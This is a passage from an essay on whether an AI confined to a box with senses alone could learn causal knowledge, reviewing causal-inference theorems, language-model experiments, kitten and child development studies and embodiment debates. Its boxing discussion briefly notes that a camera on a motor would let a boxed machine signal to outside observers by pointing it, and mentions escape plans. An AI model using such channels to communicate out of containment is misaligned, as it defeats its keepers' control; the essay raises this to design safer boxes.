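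Our world could be an exception, since nobody drew its laws at random, but that would only help with using the effects of interventions to work out what would have happened otherwise. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also shows that in every model, observations leave some questions about interventions unsettled. More data of the same kind or more computing power wouldn't help, so a superintelligence would face this limit too.

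The limit applies only to a learner that makes no assumptions about causes. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't rule out learning causes from observation, because fairly mild assumptions often make it possible. But an AI that can only watch can't test those assumptions by intervening.

### The price in experiments

One common assumption is "faithfulness", which means that variables never look unrelated just because several effects cancel out exactly. If there are also no hidden common causes, an observer can work out the direction of some effects by watching alone. Suppose that rain and a sprinkler on a timer both wet a lawn. Rain and the sprinkler are unrelated overall. But if the grass is wet and the sprinkler was off, it must have rained, so on days with wet grass the two are related. Only a shared effect produces this pattern, so the observer can conclude that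 both arrows in the causal diagram point towards the grass.

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) counts 25 possible diagrams for three variables. These fall into 11 groups whose members look the same to an observer, and only four groups contain a single diagram. For the other 21 diagrams, watching leaves the direction of at least one arrow undecided.

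Eberhardt and colleagues calculated how many experiments it takes to identify every causal arrow. In each experiment, the researcher randomizes some variables, setting them to random values that depend on nothing else, and watches the rest. If the researcher can randomize only one variable at a time, *N* variables take *N* − 1 experiments in the worst case. If the researcher can randomize any number at once, log₂(*N*) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough.

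Numbering eight variables in binary, from 000 to 111, reduces the number of experiments needed from seven to four. The first experiment randomizes the four variables whose first digit is 1, and the next two do the same for the second and third digits. Any two variables differ in some digit, so at least one experiment randomizes one of them and leaves the other alone. If the randomized variable directly affects the other, the experiment shows it. If not, the effect may run the other way or there may be no direct link. The fourth experiment, which is plain watching with nothing randomized, distinguishes these two cases.

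If the researcher can randomize at most *k* variables at once, and *k* is less than half of *N*, the worst case is (*N*/*k* − 1) + (*N*/2*k*) log₂(*k*). For 1,024 variables, the numbers are:

| Variables the researcher can randomize at once | Experiments needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| Up to 16 | 191 |
| Any number | 11 |

Using earlier results to choose each experiment doesn't reduce the worst case of *N* − 1 experiments. A superintelligence that could set only one variable at a time might therefore need as many experiments as anyone else, and extra manipulators would help it more than extra intelligence would.

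These counts assume that the variables have no hidden common causes and no feedback loops, that faithfulness holds, and that nobody has selected the cases in a biased way. They also assume that each experiment produces enough data to show exactly which variables are related, so one "experiment" may be a study with thousands of measurements. Exercise and mood probably violate the assumption of no feedback loops, since each may well affect the other. The worst case is rare, because it requires a direct link between every pair of variables.

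### Choosing where to look

Choosing the data can help even when the question isn't about causes. Suppose a new plastic melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether it melts at a given temperature. A learner who can choose the temperature starts at 500 and halves the remaining range with each test. Since 2^10 is 1,024, ten tests find the melting point to within a degree.

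If the temperatures come at random, the learner has to wait for one test just below the melting point and another just above it. After *n* random tests, the gap between the nearest test on each side is about 2/*n* of the whole range on average, so it takes about 2,000 tests to narrow the gap to one degree. An accuracy of one part in a million takes 20 chosen tests or about two million random ones.

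A passive learner can make up for this with large amounts of easily collected data. A camera beside a busy road may record 2,000 cars in an hour, while ten laboratory tests might take ten days. But for models A and B, no number of observations would be enough.

Random data also has to cover the cases that matter. If a bridge never carries more than half the load that would break it, years of video won't show it breaking. An engineer could estimate the breaking load from other knowledge about steel, but people gained much of that knowledge by breaking steel on purpose.

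### What watching can still reveal

Time order rules out some explanations, because a cause can't come after its effect. Tuesday's mood, for example, cannot have caused Monday's exercise. *Models with a Cause* proves that, under the standard assumptions, existing methods can recover a single causal model from ordered sequences of text. In *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, Math and Lienhart look for causes in one long sequence, such as the record of a vehicle's faults, using a program trained only to predict the next event.

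However, time order doesn't rule out a common cause. A barometer falls before a storm, but stopping its needle from moving won't prevent the storm. Similarly, people may have exercised on Monday because they already felt good, and still felt good on Tuesday.

The shape of the noise can also reveal the direction of an effect. Suppose one coin toss sets *X* to 1 or −1, another sets the noise to 0.6 or −0.6, and *Y* is 0.8*X* plus the noise. The means, variances and covariance are the same as in model A, but *Y* now has only four possible values: 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4.

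If *Y* were the cause, *X* would have to be 0.8*Y* plus noise that didn't depend on *Y*. But *X* is 1 whenever *Y* is 1.4 or 0.2, so the noise would have to be −0.12 in the first case and 0.84 in the second. Since the noise would then depend on *Y*, the observer can reject this direction.

When the relationship between cause and effect is linear and the noise is independent of the cause, the bell curve is the only distribution that makes it impossible to tell from observation which variable is the cause. Models A and B are therefore an unusually hard case. But an observer who isn't sure that the relationship is linear and the noise is independent can't rely on the distribution's shape to find the direction.

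Sometimes an accident can take the place of an experiment. Suppose a burst pipe closes half the gyms in a town. People whose gyms close exercise 0.5 points less than the others, and their moods are 0.4 points lower. Since the pipe didn't burst because of anybody's mood, this suggests that each point of exercise improves mood by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 points, as in model A. In model B, their moods would not have changed. But this estimate may be wrong, because people's moods may be lower from annoyance about the gym rather than from exercising less.

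In the 1850s, the physician John Snow used a natural experiment of this kind to study cholera. Two companies supplied water to neighbouring houses in London, and one took its water from a part of the Thames full of sewage. Its customers died of cholera at more than eight times the rate of the other company's. An AI that watched the whole world would come across many natural experiments, and a superintelligence would probably notice far more of them than people do. But none of them could show the effects of a drug molecule that nobody has ever made.

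A theory based largely on watching the sky can correctly predict the effect of an intervention. Newton's laws predicted how an artificial satellite would move more than two centuries before anyone launched one. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that scientists who have found the mechanism, as in Newtonian physics, can calculate the effect of any intervention from it.

Even so, Newton did more than watch. He knew of Galileo's experiments with balls rolling down slopes, and he did his own with pendulums. The solar system is also unusually easy to study, since a few large bodies account for most of what happens. A living cell contains thousands of kinds of molecules that affect one another in loops, so the success of astronomy doesn't show that watching would be enough for biology.

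### Learning from other people's experiments

An AI that can't experiment can still read about experiments in scientific papers. This is passive learning, but the results are still experimental evidence, even though someone else ran the experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) make this point about language models in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*.

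Pearl argued that a system which only fits observed data stays at the level of seeing, however sophisticated it is. In response, Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a system could learn to be a scientist by reading about earlier experiments, then make discoveries with experiments of its own.

In the main test, each round used a new simulated system of five variables. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what changed. It then received a target variable and chose the intervention that would raise that variable most. The learner saw only recordings of these rounds and learned to imitate the expert. In the recordings, variable D never affected variable E.

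Lampinen and colleagues then let the learner experiment on systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It scored close to the maximum, and its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched four simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. In a larger version with ten variables, the learner received a list of the five that mattered and experimented only on those, even when that combination had never appeared in the recordings.

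Researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. In a text game, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these features secretly determined which object earned a reward. The model saw four worked examples, in which the hidden feature was always one of the same two. When the third feature determined the reward instead, the model could discover this by experimenting, but only if the examples had included explanations or written reasoning.

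All this depends on the learner being able to intervene when it meets the new system. When Lampinen and colleagues let it only watch the new system, that was not enough, because the recordings had taught it how to investigate a system but not what it would find in this one. A boxed AI with only senses could therefore learn from a library how to design a good experiment but have no way to run it. If it could also talk, somebody like Alice could run the experiment for it.

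The simulated systems were small, with no feedback loops and few possible experiments. Lampinen and colleagues didn't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expected that models would develop more reliable strategies if they also trained by acting.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) later took passive learning further in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*. They trained a small language model on text in an invented language about 59,049 causal models, each with four variables. Some of the text gave the results of interventions, and some answered counterfactual questions about what would have happened in a different case. For 1,000 of the causal models, the training text gave only the results of interventions. The language model still answered counterfactual questions about these with an average error of 0.016, compared with about 2.2 for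 a method that always gave the same average answer.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte also found a representation of the causal model inside the network. When they altered one link in it, the network's answers changed to match. This is good evidence against the claim that a system trained only to predict can't learn to reason about causes. The result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the training text described interventions and included worked answers to questions about what would have happened in the other causal models.

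### When AI systems do their own experiments

If records of experiments were a complete substitute for doing them, an AI that learned from another AI's records should do as well as the AI that made them. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 31 simulated tasks, such as walking and moving objects. An active learner acted, saw the results and built a world model, an internal model that predicts how its surroundings will change. A passive learner then started with all of the active learner's data.

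The passive learner generally did worse. It developed slightly different habits from the active learner, which led it into situations the data hardly covered. Its world model made mistakes there, and it had no way to discover and correct them. In a simple maze, only the active learner reached the goal.

The passive learner caught up with the active learner after taking a small number of carefully chosen actions of its own, equal to about 6 per cent of the recorded data. Records that included plenty of aimless exploration also helped, but expert demonstrations alone were not enough. This suggests that records of failed and pointless experiments, which scientists rarely publish, could be very useful to a boxed AI.

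A system can also predict well without correctly identifying what causes what. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model GPT-5.2 on predicting a property of a simulated crystal and drawing the causal diagram behind it. With six variables and only observations to go on, the model got 92 per cent of its predictions right, but its diagrams scored just 0.47 on a scale where 1 means that every arrow is correct. When it could also intervene, its diagram score rose to 0.80, although the share of correct predictions fell to 80 per cent.

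Yang and colleagues also gave a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, records of good experiments that it hadn't chosen. With four variables, its predictions improved to 90 per cent, but its diagrams got worse. An AI may therefore forecast very well just by watching, but it needs the diagram to advise people on what to change.

Being able to intervene is not much use to a system that does it badly. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, gave two language models and a standard statistical method the same puzzles, first with observations only and then with some interventions. The scores combine how many of the proposed arrows were right with how many of the true arrows were found:

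| | Observations only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |

The standard method scored so low on observations because it left an arrow undecided when the data didn't settle it, while Claude guessed more freely. Drawing arrows at random scored 23.6 per cent, so GPT-5.4 learned almost nothing that improved its score. The test had only 48 puzzles, each with very little data, and neither model is among the strongest of late 2026.

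Other models have done better on easier puzzles. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) found that people learn more from tests they choose themselves, and also tested whether language models could work out which objects switch on a machine. When two objects had to be present together, GPT-5 solved 22 of 24 puzzles and the weakest model solved one. In *CausaLab*, agents that failed had typically settled on an explanation that didn't fit their own data, with about half their interventions left. Telling GPT-5-mini to check its explanation against the data raised its success rate on problems with four variables from 48 to 60 per cent. These weaknesses seem fixable, and a superintelligence would presumably not have them.

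*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) also gives some support to Lampinen and colleagues' expectation about active training. It compares ways of training language models to answer questions about causes. Without instructions on how to solve the questions, models that had learned from marks on their own fresh answers averaged 89.6 per cent, compared with 39.5 per cent for models that had learned by imitating worked answers. But during this training the models only answered questions, which a machine can do inside a box.

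Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that an AI needs to act and get feedback to understand causes, but doesn't need a physical body. They also think a program that never acts can't generalize beyond its training. The results of Lampinen's and Butkus's teams count against this second claim as a general rule, though Lampinen's learner had to act when it was given a new system.

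Their point about bodies seems right, and it matters for boxing. An AI in a sealed computer could practice intervening as much as it liked by writing programs, changing one line at a time and seeing what happened. It could learn which line makes a program crash this way, but not which of two proteins switches the other on, unless the data its keepers had given it already contained the evidence.

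## Kittens that could not steer and people who never used hands

An experiment with kittens provides much of the support for the idea that a learner has to act for itself. In *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein compared two groups of kittens, one that walked and one that only rode along. Later researchers disputed what the experiment shows. There is also evidence from people who grew up with very little movement, without hands, or without sight.

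### The kitten carousel

Held and Hein used ten pairs of kittens that had spent most of their lives in the dark. Each pair spent three hours a day in a lit drum with striped walls. One kitten wore a harness at the end of a pivoting bar and walked where it liked. The other sat in a small gondola at the opposite end. A linkage moved the gondola as the first kitten walked and turned, so both saw the stripes go by in much the same way. The gondola kitten could move its head and legs, but moving its legs did not move the gondola.

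After an average of about 30 hours in the drum, the walking kittens passed three tests. They stretched out their forepaws when somebody lowered them towards a table, and they blinked at an approaching object. The third test was the visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath one half and far below the other. The walking kittens always stepped down on the shallow side. The gondola kittens failed all three, choosing the deep side about as often as the shallow one. Their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed a moving hand, so they weren't blind. After two days of running around in a lit room, they did as well as the walking kittens.

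The experiment became famous because it separates seeing from causing what one sees. Both kittens had nearly the same view, but only one changed that view by walking. Held thought that an animal has to learn how its commands to its muscles relate to changes in what it sees, and that an animal that somebody else moves has little to learn from. He found something similar in adults wearing prisms that shifted everything to one side. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) recounts that people who walked around in the prisms learned to correct for the shift, while people an experimenter pushed in a wheelchair did not. A recent review of brain research, *What Does Dorsal Cortex Contribute to Perception?*, still uses the kitten experiment as a clear demonstration that perception and action have to develop together.

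A gondola kitten was much like an AI with senses and no manipulators, because it saw a moving scene but could not control where it went. But all three tests required the kitten to do something with its body. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, point out that both kittens may have seen the same thing, and that the gondola kitten may only have failed to learn which movement to make in response. Someone who has watched tennis for years without holding a racket can see the ball but will probably still miss it. The quick recovery doesn't settle whether the problem was sight or movement, because two days of freedom could include nearly as many hours of walking as the other kittens had needed.

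Held and Hein ruled out one simple explanation, that riding in the gondola made kittens stop responding to what they saw. In a later experiment, each kitten walked with only one eye open and rode with only the other open. It passed the tests with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other. They also found that kittens that had ridden first took longer to learn a simple visual response, once they were allowed to walk, than kittens that had always walked. Riding may have taught these kittens that what they saw had nothing to do with their own steps.

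### Toy cars and paralysed eyes

Other researchers had trouble repeating the kitten result. In 1988 Walk, Shepherd and Miller suggested that the gondola kittens had been paying less attention. They raised some kittens in a cart that stayed still in front of a track with toy racing cars. Others could drive their cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Neither group could walk, but both could tell the deep side of the visual cliff from the shallow side. Kittens that had spent as long in the light with nothing to hold their attention could not tell the two sides apart.

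This is strong evidence that kittens don't need to walk to perceive depth, but weaker evidence that they could learn by watching alone, because the kittens in front of the racetrack moved their heads and eyes a lot. When an animal moves its head sideways, near things shift across its view more than far things do, which reveals how far away they are. Bermejo and colleagues doubt that anyone could separate the effect of watching from the effect of these movements in this experiment, since a kitten that couldn't look around would probably soon lose interest in the cars.

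Hein had already found that eye movement matters. *Animal Preparations to Assess Neurophysiological Effects of Bio-Dynamic Environments* (Hein, 1980) described five kittens brought out of the dark with one eye closed and the muscles of the other paralysed. They lived in a lit laboratory and could walk around freely, but after twelve weeks they were still bumping into things. In the thirteenth week the nerves began to recover and the eye began to move. A week later the kittens ran through an obstacle course without a collision. Four others with permanent paralysis still failed after a year. Paralysis also blurs an eye's view of nearby things, but four kittens with a similar blur in an eye that could move learned within a week.

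So a kitten that can see and walk freely may still not learn to steer by sight if its eye can't turn. Once it has learned, it no longer needs to move the eye. Kittens raised in the light could still find their way with an eye that Hein paralysed afterwards. A kitten could even learn to steer with a paralysed eye if it walked around with both that eye and its mobile one open.

But some control over one's movement isn't always enough. In another of Held's prism experiments, people drove the wheelchair themselves and didn't correct for the shift as people on foot did. That seems to conflict with the results from the kittens that drove carts. Perhaps the adults needed more time because they knew how to walk but not how to drive a wheelchair, and Bermejo and colleagues expect that they would have adapted eventually. Some of the passive adults in Held's studies adapted partly or even fully, and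 other laboratories found adaptation in people who didn't move at all. Researchers at the time largely came to agree that moving oneself helps people adapt but isn't essential.

A modern version of the carousel uses mice in virtual reality. Froese and Ortiz-Garin describe pairs of mice on large trackballs in front of screens. When one mouse ran, the scene changed on both screens, so what the other mouse saw was unrelated to its own running. Attinger (2017), in *Visuomotor coupling shapes a sensorimotor circuit in mouse Cortex*, concluded that part of the visual cortex develops normally only if what a mouse sees changes with its own movement. Widmer, O'Toole and Keller, in *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration*, likewise treat this link as necessary for skills that combine sight and movement.

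Froese and Ortiz-Garin object that the second mouse didn't only lack control. It could still try to run, but the feedback it got made no sense. A boxed AI that never sends a command to a limb gets no such misleading feedback, so it may be better off than the second mouse, or than a kitten whose legs move without taking it anywhere.

In their own experiment, Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to vary only who was in control. They tested 35 pairs of blindfolded adults, who held sensors that vibrated more or less strongly depending on the distance to an object. Both sensors sat on one sliding bar, which one person moved while the other let their hand go along with it. Each had to judge which of two objects, one 5 cm wide and the other 8 cm, was wider. They found no sign that being in control helped. But adults already know what width is, so the result is only weak evidence about how they learned it,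 and several participants admitted to using tricks that didn't involve perceiving space.

### Children who have never crawled

Spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles and leaves the senses intact. Children with type 2 can sit but can't crawl or walk. If babies learn about space by moving through it, these children should have trouble learning about it. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) reviews studies that gave good reason to expect this. Babies of eight and a half months who could crawl, or had moved around in a baby-walker, were better at finding hidden toys than babies of the same age who had done neither.

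James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer tested children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy who had never crawled, walked or driven a powered wheelchair. In their first study, 12 children with an average age of 30 months watched someone hide an object under one of several cups on a tray. The experimenter then turned the tray halfway round and let the children search. They did as well as healthy children of the same age.

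In Rivière and Lécuyer's *The C-not-B error* (2003), 14 children with spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) searched for an object that had moved out of sight between three hiding places, and they did better than 14 healthy children. The healthy children tended to go straight for the last hiding place. To test whether they were acting on impulse, the researchers changed the time between the hiding and the response, and the healthy children improved dramatically. So the children with SMA probably did better because they were more careful, not necessarily because they understood space better.

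A third study tested the language of twelve French-speaking children with SMA, aged 33 months on average. They understood words for spatial relations as well as healthy children did, and used them more successfully. They were especially good with "in front of" and "behind", which children usually find hard.

These studies are small. With 12 children in each group, a comparison would reliably detect only a difference of more than about one standard deviation, so a finding of "no difference" does not rule out a moderate one. The children could also sit up and reach for the cups, so they had manipulators, though weak ones.

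The children could also use other people's hands, and Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière describe them as skilled at getting their carers to do things for them. A child who can't reach a ball can say that it's behind the chair and watch what happens when her father looks there, which gives her a good reason to learn the word "behind". Her father does for her roughly what Alice does for a boxed AI, except that he also names things, corrects her and guesses what she means. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière also suggest that the children watch their surroundings more attentively, which would fit with the kittens and the toy cars.

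Some evidence suggests that crawling does help children learn about space. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* reports on seven infants with spina bifida, a condition of the spine that delayed their crawling to an average age of about 19.6 months. After they began to crawl, they improved markedly on three tests, including one of recognising an object's shape when its size, colour and orientation changed. They were also older by then, which may explain part of the improvement. Crawling may well be the usual way for a child to learn about space, but the children with SMA evidently learned about it in another way.

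### Children who can hardly move at all

Type 1 SMA is more severe. Without treatment these children never sit, and many need help to breathe, so they are closer to a machine that can only watch. Their results are much less encouraging. *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies, one of which found that 83 per cent of 57 children with type 2 or the milder type 3 had normal or above-average IQs. In a study of 20 treated children with type 1, 11 scored below 85 on cognitive tests, compared with about 16 per cent of children in general, and three scored above 115.

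An earlier review, *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, found three studies that reported normal cognition, three that reported better than normal and three that reported worse. All three that reported worse included children with type 1.

The tests are part of the problem, because a toddler who can't pick up a block will fail an item that involves stacking blocks, whether or not she understands it. Researchers have tried to avoid this by having children answer with their eyes. In one such study, 12 untreated children with type 1 matched pictures more slowly and less accurately than healthy children, so weak hands can't account for the whole difference.

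Something other than the lack of movement may have held these children back. The protein they lack also plays a role in the brain, so the disease may have harmed their thinking directly. And they had spent much of their lives among medical equipment, with fewer chances to speak and play.

*Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 treated children with type 1 between 18 and 30 months old. Their scores for large movements were mostly at the very bottom of the scale, yet 18 had cognitive scores in the normal range. Cognitive scores correlated with the children's hand skills (0.65) but had no clear relation to their overall strength. Hand skills correlated even more strongly with language (0.75).

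Biagi and colleagues relate this to theories of embodiment, and handling things may have helped the children think. But the correlation has other possible explanations. A child who understands more may also find more to do with a toy, and a disease that affects some children's brains more than others would lower all of the more affected children's scores. The close link with language makes a common cause somewhat more plausible, since fingers play little part in learning to talk.

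### Knowing about hands without having any

Some researchers think that people understand what others are doing by silently imitating it in the parts of the brain that control their own movements. If so, a person who has never had hands should find hand actions hard to follow. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this in *Typical Action Perception and Interpretation Without Motor Simulation* (2016) with five adults born with no arms or very short ones. In eight experiments, these adults could generally recognise, predict and remember arm and hand actions as well as other people could, though results varied somewhat among the five.

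People tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of where it really is, unless that position would be awkward for a real arm. The five adults also made this error, with the same exception, so they had somehow learned what an arm can comfortably do without ever having moved one.

This is good evidence that people don't need hands to understand what hands do. But the five adults had the rest of their bodies. People born without hands often use their feet to eat, write or open doors, and they may understand grasping partly because they do it with their toes. A machine with only senses would have no other body part to use instead.

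### Knowing about colour without seeing it

Adults who have been blind from birth can use their hands, but they cannot learn the colour of a banana by touch. Whatever they know about colour must come from other people or from their own reasoning.

Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared 20 such adults with sighted people in *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019). The two groups largely agreed about the size, shape and skin texture of animals, and disagreed most about colour. If blind people relied on remembered descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because it is the easiest of these for sighted people to put into words. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is and where it lives. This lets them infer that a flamingo has feathers, because all birds do, but not that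 it is pink.

Kim, Bedny and others followed this up in *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021). Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but they reasoned about colour in the same way. They expected two bananas or two stop signs to share a colour, but not necessarily two cars, and they could explain why. They made similar judgements about invented objects that nobody could have described to them.

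They still don't know what yellow looks like. Chalmers' approach judges intelligence only by what a system can do, so by that standard the gap matters only if it leads to worse answers. Here it led to some missing facts but very little bad reasoning. The result counts against the view that every concept needs its own grounding in the senses, but it doesn't show that a mind could do without any grounding, since blind people can connect what they hear about colour to bananas they have held and peeled.

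### What a camera on a wall would lack

None of these people or animals was as restricted as a machine that receives video and can do nothing else.

| Learner | Could move itself or other things | Could choose where to look | Could get replies from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gondola kittens | No | Yes | No |
| Kittens with a paralysed eye | Yes | Only by turning the head or body | No |
| Children with type 2 SMA | Weakly, with the hands | Yes | Yes |
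| Children with type 1 SMA | Very little | Yes | Yes, often with difficulty |
| Adults born without hands | Yes, often with the feet | Yes | Yes |
| Adults born blind | Yes | No, but could explore by touch | Yes |
| A machine with senses only | No | No | No |

Control over where to look would be the easiest of these to supply, because turning a camera hardly changes the world. Keepers could put the camera on a motor, but the machine could then send messages out of the box to anyone who could see the camera, such as by pointing it left for "yes" and right for "no". It would be safer to store wide-angle video inside the box and let the machine move a small window around the picture. The machine could then choose where to look without changing anything outside. It still couldn't move its viewpoint sideways to see how far away something was, but a camera that somebody else carried around would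 provide much the same information.

If Walk, Shepherd and Miller were right that attention is what matters, the machine may not need even that, because a program can give more computing power to one part of a picture than another without moving anything.

Replies from people are harder to do without. A machine with only senses can listen to people's conversations, but it can't ask what a word means or find out that it has misunderstood. Helen Keller, Turing's example of a deaf and blind pupil, had a teacher who spelled words into her hand, and she could spell words back. To give an AI the same advantage, its keepers would have to let it talk, which is the most dangerous ability they could add.

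The people and animals also started life with brains that evolution had shaped. Chicks less than a day old avoid the deep side of a visual cliff, and so do newborn goats as soon as they can stand. Rats that have grown up in the dark avoid it when they first come into the light. These animals didn't have to learn about drops by falling, because natural selection had favored ancestors that avoided them. Children with SMA also inherit brains that evolved over hundreds of millions of years in animals that moved among solid objects. A machine would have to get the equivalent from its designers or its data, so a child who learns well without moving is only limited evidence that a machine could.

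On balance, the evidence doesn't support the claim that a mind needs manipulators to learn. Kittens that couldn't walk learned to see depth, and children who had never crawled learned about space. The claim that a learner needs some control over what it senses has more support, mainly from the kittens with paralysed eyes. But those kittens failed to learn how to guide their own bodies by sight, and a machine without a body doesn't need that skill.

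These studies don't refute the strong embodiment thesis, because everyone in them had a body and could at least move their eyes. Studies of people probably can't refute it, since a person who had never been able to move anything, even their eyes, couldn't answer a researcher's questions.

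## Language models: what systems without bodies have learned

Language models have never had bodies, so studying them can test the strong embodiment thesis in a way that studying people can't. A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. If human-level intelligence can't arise without embodiment, the model should stay well short of it however much text it is trained on.

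### The case for a body

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made his case for bodies when most AI researchers were writing programs that manipulated symbols. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, noted that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could find their way around a changing world, and that language and expert knowledge appeared almost at once after that. He concluded that sensing and moving are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple for a creature that can already do both. He therefore thought engineers should start with robots that have sensors and motors. Typed questions and answers didn't interest him, because nothing connects them to the physical world.

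In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) described a plan for a robot with vision, hearing and dexterous hands. The robot would learn to "think" by building on its bodily experiences. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), Brooks has spent much of his career promoting this view of intelligence.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad was more concerned with meaning. In 1990 he asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, an example that Mollo and Millière (2023) discuss in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Every definition leads to more Chinese characters, so the learner could keep looking them up forever without finding out what any of them stands for. As *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains, Harnad concluded that symbols can't all get their meaning from other symbols, and that some must be connected directly to the world.

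His solution, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes it, starts with the senses. A system would first learn to tell things apart and sort them into categories by how they look or sound, which would give meaning to a basic set of names. It could then learn the rest by combining those names. For example, someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from words alone.

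Harnad's solution seems to require less than Brooks's. A camera might be enough to connect "horse" and "striped" with what they stand for, so a box with senses but no manipulators could provide that connection. His claim is also about meaning, and a program might give excellent answers without meaning anything by them. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2025) still holds that ChatGPT completely lacks what he calls sensorimotor grounding. He suggests that its apparent depth may come from constraints within human language, which show up when a system learns from enough of it.

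Tan and Jaiswal (2023) wrote *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* after language models had begun to pass law exams. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches or beats people across a wide range of tasks. Tan and Jaiswal argue that a description always leaves something out. "Pork belly can be eaten" leaves out that the pork must be cooked and that the eater must have no allergy or religious objection, and nobody could list every exception. An explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat ends with the fact that other people ate bananas of that colour and were fine.

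Tan and Jaiswal also argue that there is no agreed test for AGI, so whether a machine has it depends on what experts find convincing. Exam results had not convinced them, and written tests of common sense would convince only some. Tan and Jaiswal think most experts would be convinced only by a robot that coped with the uncontrolled world for a long time.

This second argument is about persuading experts, but a machine could be superintelligent and dangerous before they agreed that it was. The argument about bananas is better, but an adviser doesn't need to have eaten a banana, because plenty of people have written down what happened when they ate one.

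Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position: A Call for Embodied AI*, argue from the way language models learn:

1. A language model learns from a fixed collection of text that engineers have chosen for it.
2. It therefore can't go and look for information it lacks, or change its beliefs when events prove them wrong.
3. It also has no stake in being right, which is why it makes things up.
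4. An agent that acts in a world and has to live with the results learns the value of truth.
5. So the way to general intelligence is to build agents that perceive, act, remember and keep learning.

They cite the kitten carousel as support but don't mention the dispute over what it shows. The first two steps described the models of the time fairly well, but they are objections to how engineers trained those models, and engineers can train models differently.

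Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) report the views of a workshop on neuroscience and AI in *NeuroAI and Beyond*. They point out that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that evolution runs continuously from the complex behaviour of other animals to that of humans. They hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They suggest it may be what separates "actual" general intelligence from the "simulated" kind that language models may already have.

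The first of these points is weak evidence, because only living things could multiply two numbers until people built machines that could in the seventeenth century. Fellous and colleagues also describe intelligence as behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce, which makes it almost certain that only organisms will qualify. The distinction between actual and simulated intelligence doesn't matter to the people guarding a box, because a good escape plan works equally well if the intelligence behind it is simulated.

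### What counts as a body

These writers define embodiment differently, so they agree less than they seem to. Ma and Narayanan, who think an AI doesn't need embodiment, use yet another definition.

| | What embodiment requires | Is a simulated body enough? | Is a program that only uses the internet embodied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Sensors and motors in the physical world | No | No |
| Tan and Jaiswal | Sensing and moving in a physical or virtual environment, much as a person does | Yes | Probably not |
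| Paolo and colleagues | Perceiving, acting on and learning from an environment of any kind | Yes | Yes, if it keeps learning |
| Fellous and colleagues | A body with physical constraints, in constant feedback with its surroundings | Yes | Probably not |
| Ma and Narayanan | A presence in the physical world | No | No |

Paolo and colleagues define embodiment most broadly. Their examples include a network router that monitors traffic and learns to direct it, so a computer in a sealed room could be embodied without moving parts. They also think the programs that choose what people see on social media are closer to embodiment than language models are, because those programs learn almost entirely from how people respond.

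Of the four definitions that supporters of embodiment use, only Brooks's would rule out an AI developing in a box. The other three allow it to learn in a simulated world, and Paolo and colleagues recommend simulators. So Ma and Narayanan's claim that intelligence doesn't require embodiment contradicts Brooks much more than it contradicts Paolo and colleagues.

### Thinking without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, defends the more radical position that a mind could think without any senses. He calls such a being a pure thinker. One example is Zoe, a character invented by the philosopher Uriah Kriegel. Zoe could presumably work out that seven is prime without ever having seen seven of anything. Chalmers holds that a pure thinker's thoughts get their content from how it reasons with them, and that they can still be true or false.

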